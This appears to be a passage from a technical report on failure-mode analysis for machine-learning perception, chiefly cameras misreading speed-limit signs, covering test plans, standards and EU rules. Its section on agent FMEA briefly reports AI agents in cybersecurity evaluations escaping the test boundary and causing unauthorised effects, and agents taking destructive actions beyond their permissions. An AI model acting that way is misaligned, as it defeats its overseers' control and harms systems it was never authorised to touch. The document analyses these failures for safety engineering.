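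| 30 read as 80 | Car speeds up in a 30 zone | Network saw few faded signs in training | Fading, low sun | Component: network classifies stored images of 30 signs | Share read as a higher limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 read as 80 | Same | Camera delivers unclear digits | Mud, ice | Component: camera films signs through soiled glass, with the network connected | Network's answer at each level of soiling | Reports a blocked view before the first wrong limit |
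| Old 80 limit stays in force | Same | Message lost at the interface | Electrical interference | Component: engineers delete messages between network and cruise control | Time until cruise control reacts | Alerts the driver and stops accelerating within 0.5 s |
| Phantom 30 limit | Hard braking, collision from behind | Network takes another object for a sign | Roadside boards, stickers on lorries | Closed loop: car drives past such objects on a track | Deceleration | No braking for the object |
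| Phantom 30 limit | Same | Cruise control acts on one image | Reflections | Closed loop: engineers insert one false limit in a simulator | Speed lost | 2 km/h |
| 50 limit arrives late | Hard braking, or speeding at the sign | Module processes images too slowly | Heat, heavy computing load | Closed loop: car approaches the sign at 100 km/h | Distance left when the limit arrives | 145 m; fail below 96 m |
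| Distance overestimated | Same | Camera tilts | Heavy luggage, worn springs | Closed loop: loaded car approaches the sign at 100 km/h | Speed at the sign, peak deceleration | 50 km/h and 3.0 m/s² |

In a closed-loop test, the car's reaction changes what the camera records next, as it does on the road. Component tests leave out this feedback. Engineers can run them on many thousands of images and see which part went wrong, but they can't tell from the first row whether the car would have reached 80 km/h before the network corrected itself.

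*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a related closed-loop test in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers altered the texture of a stop sign to fool the car's object detection and found that this could delay automatic braking. They were simulating a deliberate attack rather than wear or weather, but the same setup would work for a faded speed sign. It measures how a recognition error affects braking, which is the measurement needed for the late-limit row of the table.

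The first pass limit is the weakest entry in the plan because its figure of one in 10,000 is a guess. The braking calculation determines when a sign has to be read, but the team has no comparable calculation for how many 30 signs a network may read as 80. To defend a figure, the team would have to know how many 30 signs a car passes, how often the driver would step in and what risk to pedestrians is acceptable.

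### When speed and distance are wrong together

Campean and colleagues analyse the failure modes of the two outputs separately and then combine the lists. They argue that this is correct because the module can give the right distance to a sign even when it misreads the number. They add that the team should account for any correlation between the failures.

The argument shows that either output can fail alone, which is enough for a complete list of single failures. It does not show that errors in the two outputs are statistically independent. There is good reason to doubt that they are, because both outputs come from the same camera image and, in a typical design, the same network.

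Low sun is an obvious common cause. Suppose the sun dazzles the camera at one sign in 100. When it does, the network gets the speed wrong one time in ten and the distance wrong one time in ten, and otherwise it makes no errors. Over all signs, each error then occurs once in 1,000. An engineer who assumed independence would expect both together at one sign in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

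The actual figure, even if glare is the only thing that connects the errors, is

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

a hundred times higher.

A speed-limit sticker on a lorry could directly produce both errors. The limit on it does not apply to the car. If the module calculates distance from a sign's apparent size and is set up for speed signs 60 centimetres across, it would place a 20-centimetre sticker that is 20 metres ahead at 60 metres, three times the true distance.

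The combination also matters for the effect, because how hard a car brakes for a phantom 30 limit depends on where the module places it. At 100 km/h, slowing for a 30 limit placed 120 metres ahead requires braking at 2.9 m/s², which is firm but within the European cap. At 40 metres, it requires 8.8 m/s², close to emergency braking. A row for "phantom 30 limit" that omits the distance groups these two cases together.

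Pass limits have the same problem. The 48-metre margin in the braking example is available once. Suppose a team tests the outputs separately and accepts a delay of one second, which uses up 28 metres, and an overestimate of 30 metres. Either error alone leaves the car within 3.0 m/s². With both, it has only 87 metres left and needs 3.3 m/s². So the team should give delay and distance error a joint budget,

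(speed × delay) + overestimate ≤ 48 metres,

and record both outputs in every run. The records would show how often the errors coincide.

### Experiments with damaged camera images

*Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* (Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2022) reports a large experiment of the kind in the table's first two rows. The researchers simulated 13 camera failures, including dirt, rain, ice, a cracked lens and faults in the chip that processes the raw image. They varied the settings, such as the strength of blur, to make 103 variants in total. They applied each variant to every picture in three public collections of German, Italian and Belgian signs, which gave 309 damaged datasets. They then tested three well-known image networks that they had trained on the undamaged pictures.

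The networks classified single images and groups of three, and a second classifier combined the answers for each group. On undamaged single images, the best network for each collection was right 96 to 99.7 percent of the time, and with groups the best combinations reached 100 percent.

Damage changed this a great deal. Atif reports the detailed results in his 2023 thesis. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, at the worst setting of each failure. Each figure is for whichever of the three networks performed best.

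| Camera failure | German, one image | German, three | Italian, one image | Italian, three | Belgian, one image | Belgian, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 1.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Ice | 26.5 | 2.4 | 59.9 | 40.7 | 39.4 | 37.5 |
| Broken lens | 52.5 | 11.2 | 35.4 | 22.0 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Wrong brightness | 40.2 | 6.9 | 60.1 | 51.0 | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Image noise | 57.4 | 37.7 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 77.0 | 77.3 |

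Atif and colleagues conclude that using several images makes recognition significantly more robust. The results for German signs support this, but for Belgian signs the gain is small, and with heavy noise there is none. Each Belgian group shows one sign from three cameras at the same moment, whereas the German and Italian groups follow a sign as the car approaches. But the Italian results also remain poor. An engineer who tested only on German signs would therefore overestimate the method.

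Some of the worst settings produced almost black or almost white pictures that even a person might not have been able to read. For these, it makes more sense to require that the system recognise a useless image and give no answer than to require a correct one. Atif later trained a detector to discard such images, which improved accuracy further but left the system without an answer more often. In FMEA terms, the detector turns some wrong limits into missing ones. Whether that is safer depends on the car. If the cruise control keeps the previous limit when it gets no new one, it will stay at 80 after missing a 30 sign on an 80 road.

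The experiment covers only part of what the cruise-control team needs to know. The researchers merged the signs of three countries into nine classes by shape, colour and content, so the accuracies probably don't show how often a network misreads a 30 sign as an 80. Atif also points out that accuracy weights all mistakes equally. The researchers used pictures already cropped to the sign, so the tests could not reveal missed or phantom signs, and the networks did not estimate distance. Atif acknowledges that the artificial dirt and ice may not look like real dirt and ice.

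On Atif's hardware, the slowest network needed 1.4 seconds to process an image, and 1.6 seconds when a second classifier combined two images. He considered this fast enough because a car rarely samples more than one image a second for sign recognition. At 100 km/h, however, the car covers about 45 metres in 1.6 seconds, nearly all of the 48-metre margin in the braking calculation. The fastest network needed 0.4 seconds, or about 10 metres. Current hardware should be much faster, but the comparison shows why a team should not choose a network on accuracy alone.

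*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a newer tool for such tests, software that adds faults to recorded camera images. The faults fall into five categories: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these, such as a broken lens with condensation. The software records the fault, its severity and the random numbers used for each image, so another engineer can recreate the damage exactly. This would help a team check whether a retrained network still passes the old tests.

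Secci and Ceccarelli (2020), in *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, fed damaged camera images to a trained driving program in a simulator and used its misbehaviour to judge the safety risk of each failure. For an FMEA, their approach links a camera fault to its effect on the vehicle, which accuracy figures cannot do.

### What the European rules test

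The EU regulation on intelligent speed assistance has applied since July 2022. The car must show the current speed limit and either warn a driver who exceeds it or slow the car down. Drivers can override the system or switch it off, and the preamble says they are always responsible for obeying the limit. The preamble also describes the system as "best-effort" assistance that need not read signs better than an average driver.

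The September 2023 consolidated version of the regulation requires two main tests of sign reading before a car model gets approval. In the first, the testing body puts up at least three different numerical speed signs that are not in the car's digital map. The car must display each limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign.

The cruise control in the example needs to know the speed limit well before the car passes the sign. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 56 metres in the two seconds the test allows after the sign. The rules then allow the speed control another 1.5 seconds to react, which adds 42 metres. With deceleration capped at 3.0 m/s², slowing to 50 km/h takes at least 96 metres more. The car could therefore pass the test and reach the new limit only 194 metres past the sign. That may be reasonable for a system that backs up an attentive driver, but for a feature that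 slows the car itself, the manufacturer needs to set its own stricter requirement.

The second test is a drive of 400 kilometres on public roads, or slightly less if the results are steady. Town roads, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 percent of it must be in darkness. The score is the share of the distance over which the car has the right limit:

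score = (distance with the correct limit / total distance) × 100%.

The car needs at least 90 percent overall and 80 percent on each type of road.

Because the score counts distance, it barely reflects the two failures drivers complained about. A car that read 30 as 80 throughout a 300-metre school zone would lose less than 0.1 of a percentage point. A phantom limit lasting two seconds would lower the score even less, however hard the car braked. The testers may also agree to leave out a false detection if it came from a very realistic stationary sign that didn't apply.

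Most of the noise factors in the illustrative plan are missing from these tests as well. The requirements apply at least to undamaged, uncovered signs, without blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow. The score also leaves out signs that are partly hidden or point the wrong way, unless the manufacturer asks to include them. The regulation relies on governments for the quality of the signs, and its preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) encourages member states to place them correctly.

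The manufacturer formally has wider duties. It must identify difficult situations across the EU and show by analysis how the system handles them. An FMEA with a proper list of noise factors would be a natural source for both. The manufacturer must also keep the system at the required reliability for at least 14 years after the car is built. Degraded function is therefore relevant to sign reading after all, because the score can fall as new sign designs appear or the lens clouds over.

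Only one short provision deals with machine learning. It requires testers to take the technology into account when they assess reliability on the road, and to let the manufacturer drive the car beforehand for more than the usual 100 kilometres if that is reasonable, though never on the test route. This exclusion stops a system that learns while driving from learning the route before the test. If the manufacturer trained a network before building the car, the training data could still have included the same roads, a case the provision does not mention.

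The European Commission considers a camera combined with satellite positioning and a digital map the most reliable design. In the braking example, the map also provides a permanent 50 limit long before the camera can read the sign. The camera remains essential for temporary signs at roadworks, so the first test uses signs that the map does not contain. A map can also introduce a new failure, since an outdated entry may conflict with a correctly read sign. The cruise control therefore needs a rule for which one to follow.

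The regulation also requires manufacturers to report how much of the time drivers of cars in use leave the system on and how often they override the detected limit. The authorities were to send the combined figures to the Commission from July 2024. Drivers may override the system because they noticed a wrong limit or because they want to go faster, so these figures don't measure how well the cars read signs.

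## The case for failure lists specific to machine learning

The row "30 read as 80" in the illustrative test plan lists only one cause inside the network, a guess that the training data had too few faded signs. The function-based taxonomy classifies the misreading as a partial function, a wrong value, whether the network rarely saw this class of sign in training, the roads have changed since, or somebody stuck tape on the sign to fool it. A tester has to choose between these suspected causes because each calls for a different experiment.

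| Suspected weakness | Experiment | Why overall accuracy may hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare class | Count errors separately for each sign | Misreading all 20 examples of a rare sign among 10,000 images costs 0.2 percentage points |
| Poor calibration | Compare the network's confidence with how often it is right | Accuracy ignores confidence |
| Shifted data | Collect new images where the car now drives | Test images often come from the same source as the training images |
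| Attack | Search for the alteration that does the most damage | Random alterations seldom include the one an attacker would choose |

Calibration means that confidence matches results. Among all the answers a well-calibrated network gives with confidence p, a share p is correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

A network that reports 95 percent confidence on 1,000 signs and gets 800 of them right is badly calibrated, so the cruise control can't rely on those confidence scores to reject doubtful readings.

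Attacks are a particular problem for FMEA because the attacker picks the time and place, so past drives give no basis for an occurrence rating. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues divided machine-learning failures into intentional ones, which an adversary causes, and unintentional ones. Later lists are more detailed and differ considerably in what they classify.

### Classification errors and what the car does next

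A University of Waterloo group including Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki proposed classification FMEA, or C-FMEA, in 2019. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a safety analysis that identifies failure modes and risk levels in perception models. Czarnecki's slide set *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* gives the method's main steps.

The analysts start with a hierarchy of classes. In Czarnecki's sample, pedestrians and cyclists belong to a foreground class, everything else is background, and a class called "any" covers both foreground and background. A network that cannot tell a pedestrian from a cyclist may then output "foreground", which is correct but less specific. Czarnecki calls this under-classification, and finds such abstract classes easier to analyse than a list of probabilities.

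The next step is to build a confusion matrix, a table with the true classes down the side and the network's answers across the top. Three true classes and five possible answers make 15 cells, of which three are exact, five are true but vague, and seven are wrong. The vague and wrong cells form a complete list of candidate failure modes for these classes. Czarnecki arranges the cases in an order related to safety, with examples such as a pedestrian mistaken for road or a mannequin mistaken for a pedestrian.

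Risk arises through the driving policy, the rules by which the car reacts to what it perceives. For each cell of the confusion matrix, the analysts compare what the car will do with what it should have done. The difference consists of added risk and "progress cost", the time lost to needless caution. Czarnecki's driving case follows this order. It describes the class hierarchy, the perception module and the policy, then assesses departures from the policy for safety and progress, and finally transfers the results to the confusion matrix.

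In a hypothetical example of the last step, the car passes pedestrians at 20 km/h, cyclists at 30 and background objects at 50, and it treats a vague answer as the most vulnerable class the answer could include.

| True class | Network's answer | Speed | Added risk | Progress cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Foreground | 20 km/h | None | None |
| Pedestrian | Cyclist | 30 km/h | Moderate | None |
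| Pedestrian | Background | 50 km/h | High | None |
| Cyclist | Foreground | 20 km/h | None | Small |
| Statue | Pedestrian | 20 km/h | Low | Larger |

If the car also passed cyclists at 20 km/h, confusing them with pedestrians would add no risk, even though the network would make the same errors.

The same treatment helps with speed signs. Suppose two networks are each tested on 10,000 signs for 30 and 10,000 for 80. The first reads ten of the 30s as 80 and 90 of the 80s as 30, and the second has those counts swapped. Both are 99.5 percent accurate and all their errors are partial functions, yet a car using the second would speed up in a 30 zone nine times as often. A car using the first would brake more often for no reason, which can also be dangerous. The earlier test plan had a row for "30 read as 80", but nothing in the eight failure types required one. A country with ten speed limits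 has 90 possible confusions, and C-FMEA requires the team to look at each.

The confusion matrix treats each answer separately, but a car acts on a stream of images. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) therefore define patterns of errors. In one of their examples, a car waiting to turn left fails to detect an oncoming vehicle over several frames and pulls out. A pattern might be "misses a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30 percent of the frames". The hazard is the pattern together with the driving scenario in which it leads to a crash. Analysts need experiments as well as reasoning to find out which sequences of errors are dangerous.

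Error rates for single images are a poor guide to such sequences. If a network misread one image in 100 and the errors were independent, five misreadings in a row would have a probability of

0.01⁵ = 1/10,000,000,000.

Two seconds of glare affect 60 consecutive images at 30 images a second, so misreadings will tend to come in runs. A robustness test drawn from C-FMEA should therefore use recordings of a car approaching a sign and count the runs of misreadings long enough to change the car's speed.

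### Guidewords for a car's view of the road

Chemical engineers have long examined pipework with a method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which they apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow and ask what would happen. Software engineers later simplified the method for data, but their version assumed simple values such as a single number. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, considered camera images too rich for that version and went back to the original guidewords. They arrived at ten guidewords, given here with illustrative examples from sign reading.

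| Guideword | Deviation in perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant element | Misses a 30 sign |
| More | Reports several elements too many | Counts reflections in a glass building as signs |
| Less | Reports several too few | Finds one of three signs on a gantry |
| As well as | Reports something that isn't there | Phantom 30 sign |
| Part of | Misses something that is there | Misses the "lorries only" plate under a limit |
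| Other than/instead | Gives the wrong class | 30 read as 80 |
| Reverse | Gets the sign of a value wrong | Places a sign behind the car instead of ahead |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than safety requires | Car slows half a kilometre before a limit |
| Late | Identifies it too late for safe behaviour | 50 limit arrives at 60 metres |
| Intermittent | Finds it in some images only, or changes its class | 30, then 80, then 30 |

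Molloy and McDermid admit that the first five overlap and might reduce to false positives and false negatives. They added "intermittent" because of experience with real malfunctions. In the seconds before Uber's test car fatally hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, its software repeatedly changed its classification of her, identifying her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. With each change, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. These changes would appear in an accuracy figure as a few wrong labels, even though they prevented that prediction.

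Some deviations do no harm. In one of the paper's examples, a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which matters only if the car slows down and the driver behind doesn't expect it. The analysts therefore look for deviations that make the car's picture of its surroundings differ significantly from reality in a way that could be dangerous, since the software that decides how to drive has no other picture to check against.

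The team describes the environment in scenarios, each of which lists the type of road, any weather restrictions, the other people and vehicles involved, the event that starts it and what should happen. The team then applies the guidewords to one piece of information at a time, such as the distance to the car in front, and records the hazard, consequences, causes and any new safety requirement. Low sun can appear both as a scenario condition and as a cause. Molloy and McDermid want the team to have chosen the sensors and the kind of model by this stage, whereas Campean's failure types can be useful before either choice.

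Their road-vehicle example is a system that keeps a car in its lane. They break it down from the service the driver sees, through capabilities and functions, to the implementations and the sensors that supply the data. In this breakdown, the car can locate other vehicles by radar, camera or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but it recognises traffic signs only with the forward camera. If glare blinded that camera, the car could still locate the vehicle ahead by radar or lidar, but it could not read signs.

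The analysis is partial and meant to illustrate the method. The number of combinations is a difficulty, since ten guidewords applied to five pieces of information in 20 scenarios already give 1,000 questions. Molloy and McDermid suggest choosing a suitable level of detail and skipping guidewords that repeat an earlier result. They leave user feedback to future work, so their case for the guidewords depends on how well the words fit known malfunctions.

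### Six questions about an unstable recommendation

Like the function failure types, the guidewords describe single observations. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) instead ask how a machine behaves over many inputs. They wrote their questions for AI that works alongside people.

| Property | Question, in short | Applied to the sign reader |
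|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable answer? | Share of signs read correctly, by type and region |
| Bias | Do the bad answers have a persistent structure? | Errors mostly turn 30 into 80 |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same answer? | The same image, shown twice |
| Stability | How much does a small change in the input alter the answer? | Slightly more glare |
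| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | Confidence on images it misreads |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gracefully at the edge of the intended conditions? | Sun lower than in any training image |

Here robustness concerns the limits of the operating conditions, while the mathematical definition used in research on attacks is closer to stability. A team that adopts the table should settle on its own wording before writing a test plan.

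The worked example is an invented air-traffic system. It draws on an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing and an AI recommends where to fit it into the landing sequence. The controller can accept the recommendation or make another plan.

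Larwood and colleagues draw the controller's and the machine's decisions as two connected loops and look for failures wherever information passes between them. Two such failures are that the recommended sequence keeps changing and that the controller cannot make sense of it in time. They find that the second failure may lead the controller to ignore the AI altogether or to follow it without understanding why. Its possible causes are unusual data at the edge of the operating conditions and a sequence that is sensitive to small changes.

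Instability is thus a failure mode in one row of their analysis and a cause in another, as is usual in FMEA.

They also explain how a later part of the system can dampen a failure. Hysteresis, for example, prevents small fluctuations from switching a system back. A cruise control could use a related rule and change the limit only after three identical readings, which takes a tenth of a second at 30 images a second. This would remove flicker, but not a misreading that lasts as long as the glare. Two unstable parts in a row may instead amplify the problem. Tests of the sign reader alone would reveal neither effect, which favours the whole-system analysis that Campean and colleagues want.

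### FMEA for agents that use tools and keep memory

A sign reader produces a limit and a distance, whereas an AI agent can search documents, run software, store notes for later use and change files or settings. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend FMEA to AI agents and sort their failures into four levels. Their table of 12 failure modes gives typical causes, detection signals and engineering controls for each. The four entries here are selected from that table.

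| Level | Failure mode | Cause | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | Drift | New users, sensors or policies | Errors on a fixed set of check cases | Monitoring and targeted re-evaluation |
| 2. Operational loop | False or outdated memory | Stored notes never expire | Agent reuses stale information | Filters on what it stores, expiry, deletion |
| 3. Agentic conduct (also level 2) | Unsafe action | Too many permissions, mistaken target | Attempted destructive command | Independent approval, rollback |
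| 4. Network and governance | Information lost between agents | Repeated summarising | Critical facts missing after a handover | Pass on extracts from the sources |

Level 2 covers whether the agent made its checks and stopped when it should have. Level 3 covers whether its actions stayed within what its operators had authorised. An agent could follow every step of its procedure and still delete a file it had no permission to touch. One incident can involve all four levels. In recent cybersecurity evaluations, for example, agents reached real systems outside the test. In Pan and colleagues' analysis, the agents found a way out, carried on past the boundary and caused unauthorised effects, while the people running the evaluation supervised them too weakly.

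Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it by an invalid argument, and they count it as a success when the agent notices a gap in its reasoning and asks a person for help. A test that checks only final answers misclassifies both cases. To test memory, testers would have to plant false or contradictory notes, ask the agent to delete information, and check later whether the notes still affect what it does.

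The table has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection, so readers cannot set priorities from it alone. Pan and colleagues use published incidents to identify causes but do not calculate rates from them, because the reports seldom record how much the systems were used. Their three case studies cover test drives of autonomous vehicles, a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation of perception errors. None applies the 12 failure modes to an agent, so the choice of modes has less support than the general advice to record exposure and analyse the whole system.

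### The same misread sign in each list

A car approaches a 30 speed-limit sign with the low sun behind it. The network classifies the sign as 80 in most images, with 95 percent confidence, and as 30 in the rest.

| List | Entry for the misreading | What a tester would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Function failure types (Campean and colleagues) | Partial function, or intermittent if the correct limit comes and goes | Whether the limit is right and on time |
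| Kumar and colleagues | Unintentional | Natural conditions instead of attacks |
| Classification FMEA | "30 read as 80" | How the car reacts and how dangerous that is |
| Perception guidewords (Molloy and McDermid) | Other than/instead, or intermittent | Camera and network together in a low-sun scenario |
| Six questions (Larwood and colleagues) | Bias, stability, uncertainty or robustness | Answers across many related images |
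| AI-FMEA (Pan and colleagues) | Brittleness or miscalibration | Change in the answer as glare increases, and errors made with high confidence |

The last two rows come closest to the suspicion about the model itself that the tester wanted. Neither gives a single answer. Larwood and colleagues don't intend theirs to, since they offer the questions as different ways of looking at the same interaction. That is fine for planning tests, but it would be a nuisance in a database of failures, where one team might file the misreading under stability and another under robustness.

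The tester could learn more by photographing the sign with the sun at several heights and with several exposures. Cameras handle scenes with both very bright and very dark areas worse than human eyes do, as Molloy and McDermid point out, so the digits may have been lost before the image reached the network. If a person can still read them in the recording, the network is the more likely cause. Varying the glare in small steps would then show whether the network's answer changes suddenly, and the confidence values would show whether the cruise control had any warning. None of the lists includes low sun as a test condition, though the scenario template has a place for the weather.

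### Failure modes or causes?

Supporters of the function-based analysis can accept most of these weaknesses and enter them in the cause column. The failure mode is still "30 read as 80", and its cause is sparse training data or sensitivity to glare.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), two of whom also worked on C-FMEA, had already given a good argument for this reply in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They accept that some faults are specific to machine learning, such as those in a network's structure, learning algorithm or training set. But they argue that such a fault can only raise the error rate, and that the result is an incorrect output for some input, as with most software failures. They conclude that the standard's existing recommendations on failure analysis still apply. C-FMEA is consistent with this, because its cells are wrong or vague outputs sorted by what the car does next.

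*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) contains a layout that would suit the reply. Its FMEA-like table for pedestrian recognition separates the class of error from the insufficiency in the model and from the underlying cause, and adds measures for design and operation. The misread sign could have these rows:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure in operation |
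|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 read as 80 | Answer changes with glare | Few backlit signs in training | Collect backlit signs | Compare the limit with a map |
| 30 read as 80 | Confuses worn digits | Labellers marked some worn 30s as 80s | Have several people label each sign | Compare the limit with a map |

Both rows have the same failure mode and severity, but a tester would treat them differently because adding more glare to the tests would expose the first and do little to expose the second.

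The cause column needs its own prompts. The handbook's failure types help a team think of failure modes, but an engineer who knows brackets and motors may not know why a network would fail. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) identifies factors that could serve as prompts, including unclear class definitions, gaps in the development data, difficult scenes, sensor limits, inconsistent labels, the trained model itself and differences between development and use. Causes in the data and training also trace back to how the developers built the model, which Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) analyses as a process.

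Poor calibration fits the column less neatly. When a network reads 30 as 80, overconfidence prevents the next component from detecting the mistake but doesn't cause it. The function-based analysis will miss this if the team specifies only the limit and the distance as outputs. If the team also specifies confidence as an output with its own required accuracy, confidence that is too high becomes a failure mode of that output.

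Drift counts as a failure mode if the team states the requirement as a rate, as it could for the headlamp network. A network that misreads slightly more signs each year then has a degraded failure under an older definition that Campean and colleagues review, which requires the failure to be both gradual and partial.

The reply is harder to defend for agents. An unauthorised action could count as unintended function, but an agent that can run arbitrary commands has no short list of outputs from which to derive the failure modes. Memory also complicates the rule that a wrong input is a failure of the preceding function. When an agent reads its own old note, the preceding function is the same agent at an earlier time, and the note may have been correct when the agent wrote it. The team would have to treat keeping notes up to date as a separate function with its own requirements and tests. Unlike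 the eight general failure types, Pan and colleagues' entry for outdated memory would remind the team to do so.

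## The case for analysing how the model is made

A network can misread a 30 speed-limit sign as 80 because its training data included too few backlit signs or was labelled carelessly. Either mistake happens months before the car encounters the sign, and the engineers who analyse the finished car learn of it only if somebody tells them how the developers worked.

Factories have long had the same problem. If a press runs too cold and makes brittle brush cards, engineers need to fix the press, so a process FMEA examines the press. Some engineers want to treat a model the same way, as the output of a production line that runs from a request for data to released software. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a recorded discussion from June 2025, the company's Paul Schmitt says that a quality process will give a quality model.

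One reason to analyse how a model is made is that the model itself is hard to inspect. Zeller notes in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* that a model is hard to split into blocks that people understand. When a network misreads a sign, usually no single parameter is wrong. But people wrote the data request, planned the routes and instructed the image labellers, and an engineer can check that work.

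A better reason is that one mistake can spoil both the model and the test that should catch it. Suppose the labelling instructions say to mark a 3 as an 8 whenever its left side looks closed, and the same people label the training and test images. The network learns to read worn 30 signs as 80, and the test counts those answers as correct. More test images labelled by the same people would not expose the error, but anyone who read the instructions could spot it.

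*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, found that practitioners run into problems at every stage of the work. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) had already divided the making of a model into data management, learning and verification, and looked for ways to assure each. The standard ISO 21448 describes the need to analyse how developers train a model, and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists FMEA "at the process level" among its methods. Torc objects that the standards give developers little guidance on how to do this analysis.

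### From data request to feedback

Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, and TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, published the ML FMEA in 2025 to supply the missing guidance. The method divides the making of a model into eleven steps and names each with a verb and an object, much as the handbook recommends for functions. The paper lists three to six potential failures for each step, and the table gives one of them with a mitigation from the paper.

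| Step | Potential failure | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Requests leave out data the model needs | Define the problem and goals clearly |
| 2. Collect data | Data does not match the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
| 3. Ingest data | Sensor messages go missing in transmission | Buffer and resend them |
| 4. Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed | Check automatically for outliers, gaps and duplicates |
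| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Use a standard cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | Model overfits | Cross-validate |
| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant features make the model less accurate | Remove them |
| 8. Analyze model | Team relies on a single measure of performance | Use several |
| 9. Deploy model | Model goes on learning in use and learns something wrong | Switch off learning in use |
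| 10. Validate model | Test data derives from the training data | Collect an independent set |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift and set safety indicators |

Ingesting data means bringing recordings from many vehicles and sensors into one store. A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Developers cross-validate a model by training it several times, each time holding back a different part of the data for testing.

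Deployment comes before validation because Torc uses "deploying" to mean moving the model from the cloud to the processor it will run on, which has far less memory and computing power. The team then validates the model in that form before releasing it to the field.

The step names are phrased as functions, but they aren't measurable, as an FMEA requires. For example, a team can't tell whether it has succeeded at "Validate data" unless it adds a figure, such as requiring the checks to find 99 percent of images with a wrong time stamp.

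Torc also provides a template for a process FMEA worksheet with four columns already filled in: the pipeline step, the failure modes, their causes and the usual controls. The team adds the effects on the larger system, the ratings, the actions and their owners. The worksheet still multiplies the ratings into an RPN, which the 2019 handbook had abandoned.

Guide words connect a failure mode to its causes. For preprocessing, the failure mode is "insufficient data preprocessing". The guide word "missing" points to badly handled missing values, "incorrect" to wrong scaling, and "too little" to inadequate feature engineering (choosing and constructing the quantities the model learns from). These three items are potential failures in the paper's main text but causes in the template. A table in the paper also matches the cause column to the effects column of an ordinary process FMEA, probably by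 mistake.

Some of the mitigations do not fit their failures. For a badly chosen algorithm, the paper recommends an automated search for the best settings, which would tune the algorithm but not replace it. Torc's conference slides make a better suggestion, to train several kinds of model on the same pipeline and compare them. For delays in ingesting data, the paper recommends quality checks, which would not speed up ingestion. A team should therefore treat the entries as prompts for its own analysis. Torc has put the template online for others to change and expects each industry to need its own pipeline.

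Machine-learning specialists already know most of these mitigations. According to Torc, they typically apply them when a model performs worse than expected, and the template is meant to make them consider every step beforehand.

### A network trained in summer

Torc gives the change of seasons as an example of how slow data collection can leave a model with outdated information. A hypothetical case shows how far such a gap can travel. A team in Berlin requests 100,000 images of speed signs by the end of July. The request specifies the signs and the types of road but leaves out the season and the time of day. The drivers record everything in June and July between nine and five, when the sun stays at least 30 degrees above the horizon. At noon in midwinter, it reaches only

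90° − 52.5° (latitude) − 23.4° (tilt of the Earth's axis) ≈ 14°.

| Step | What happens | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data requests | Request omits season and time of day | It covers every sign and road type |
| Collect data | Drivers record only under a high sun | Images match the request |
| Validate data | All files pass | Each image is complete and in the right format |
| Train model | Network sees no sign with a low sun behind it | Cross-validation compares summer images with summer images |
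| Analyze model | Team studies the few errors it finds | There are no backlit signs to misread |
| Validate model | Network gets 99.9 percent right on new roads | Drivers recorded those roads in July too |

In December, the sun is low behind a 30 speed limit sign as a customer's car approaches. A person could still read the digits in the camera's image, but the network classifies the sign as 80 and the cruise control speeds the car up. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* describes a similar effect in its own FMEA, where a 60 km/h sign is misclassified as 120 and the car speeds dangerously.

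The test result was accurate for the conditions it covered. Let w be the share of signs that a car meets in low sun. The overall error rate is then

w × (error rate in low sun) + (1 − w) × (error rate in high sun).

In the July test, w was zero, so the team measured only the second rate, 0.1 percent. If 10 percent of the signs in a year's driving are backlit and the network misreads 5 percent of those, the overall rate is

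0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.59%,

nearly six times the measured figure.

The simplest of Torc's mitigations comes at the first step, where Torc recommends that data requests include constraints such as region, season, time of day and rain or snow. Here, an extra line in the request would have been enough. An independent test set would help only if someone recorded it in another season. Monitoring for drift would probably reveal the problem in December, when customers would already be on the road.

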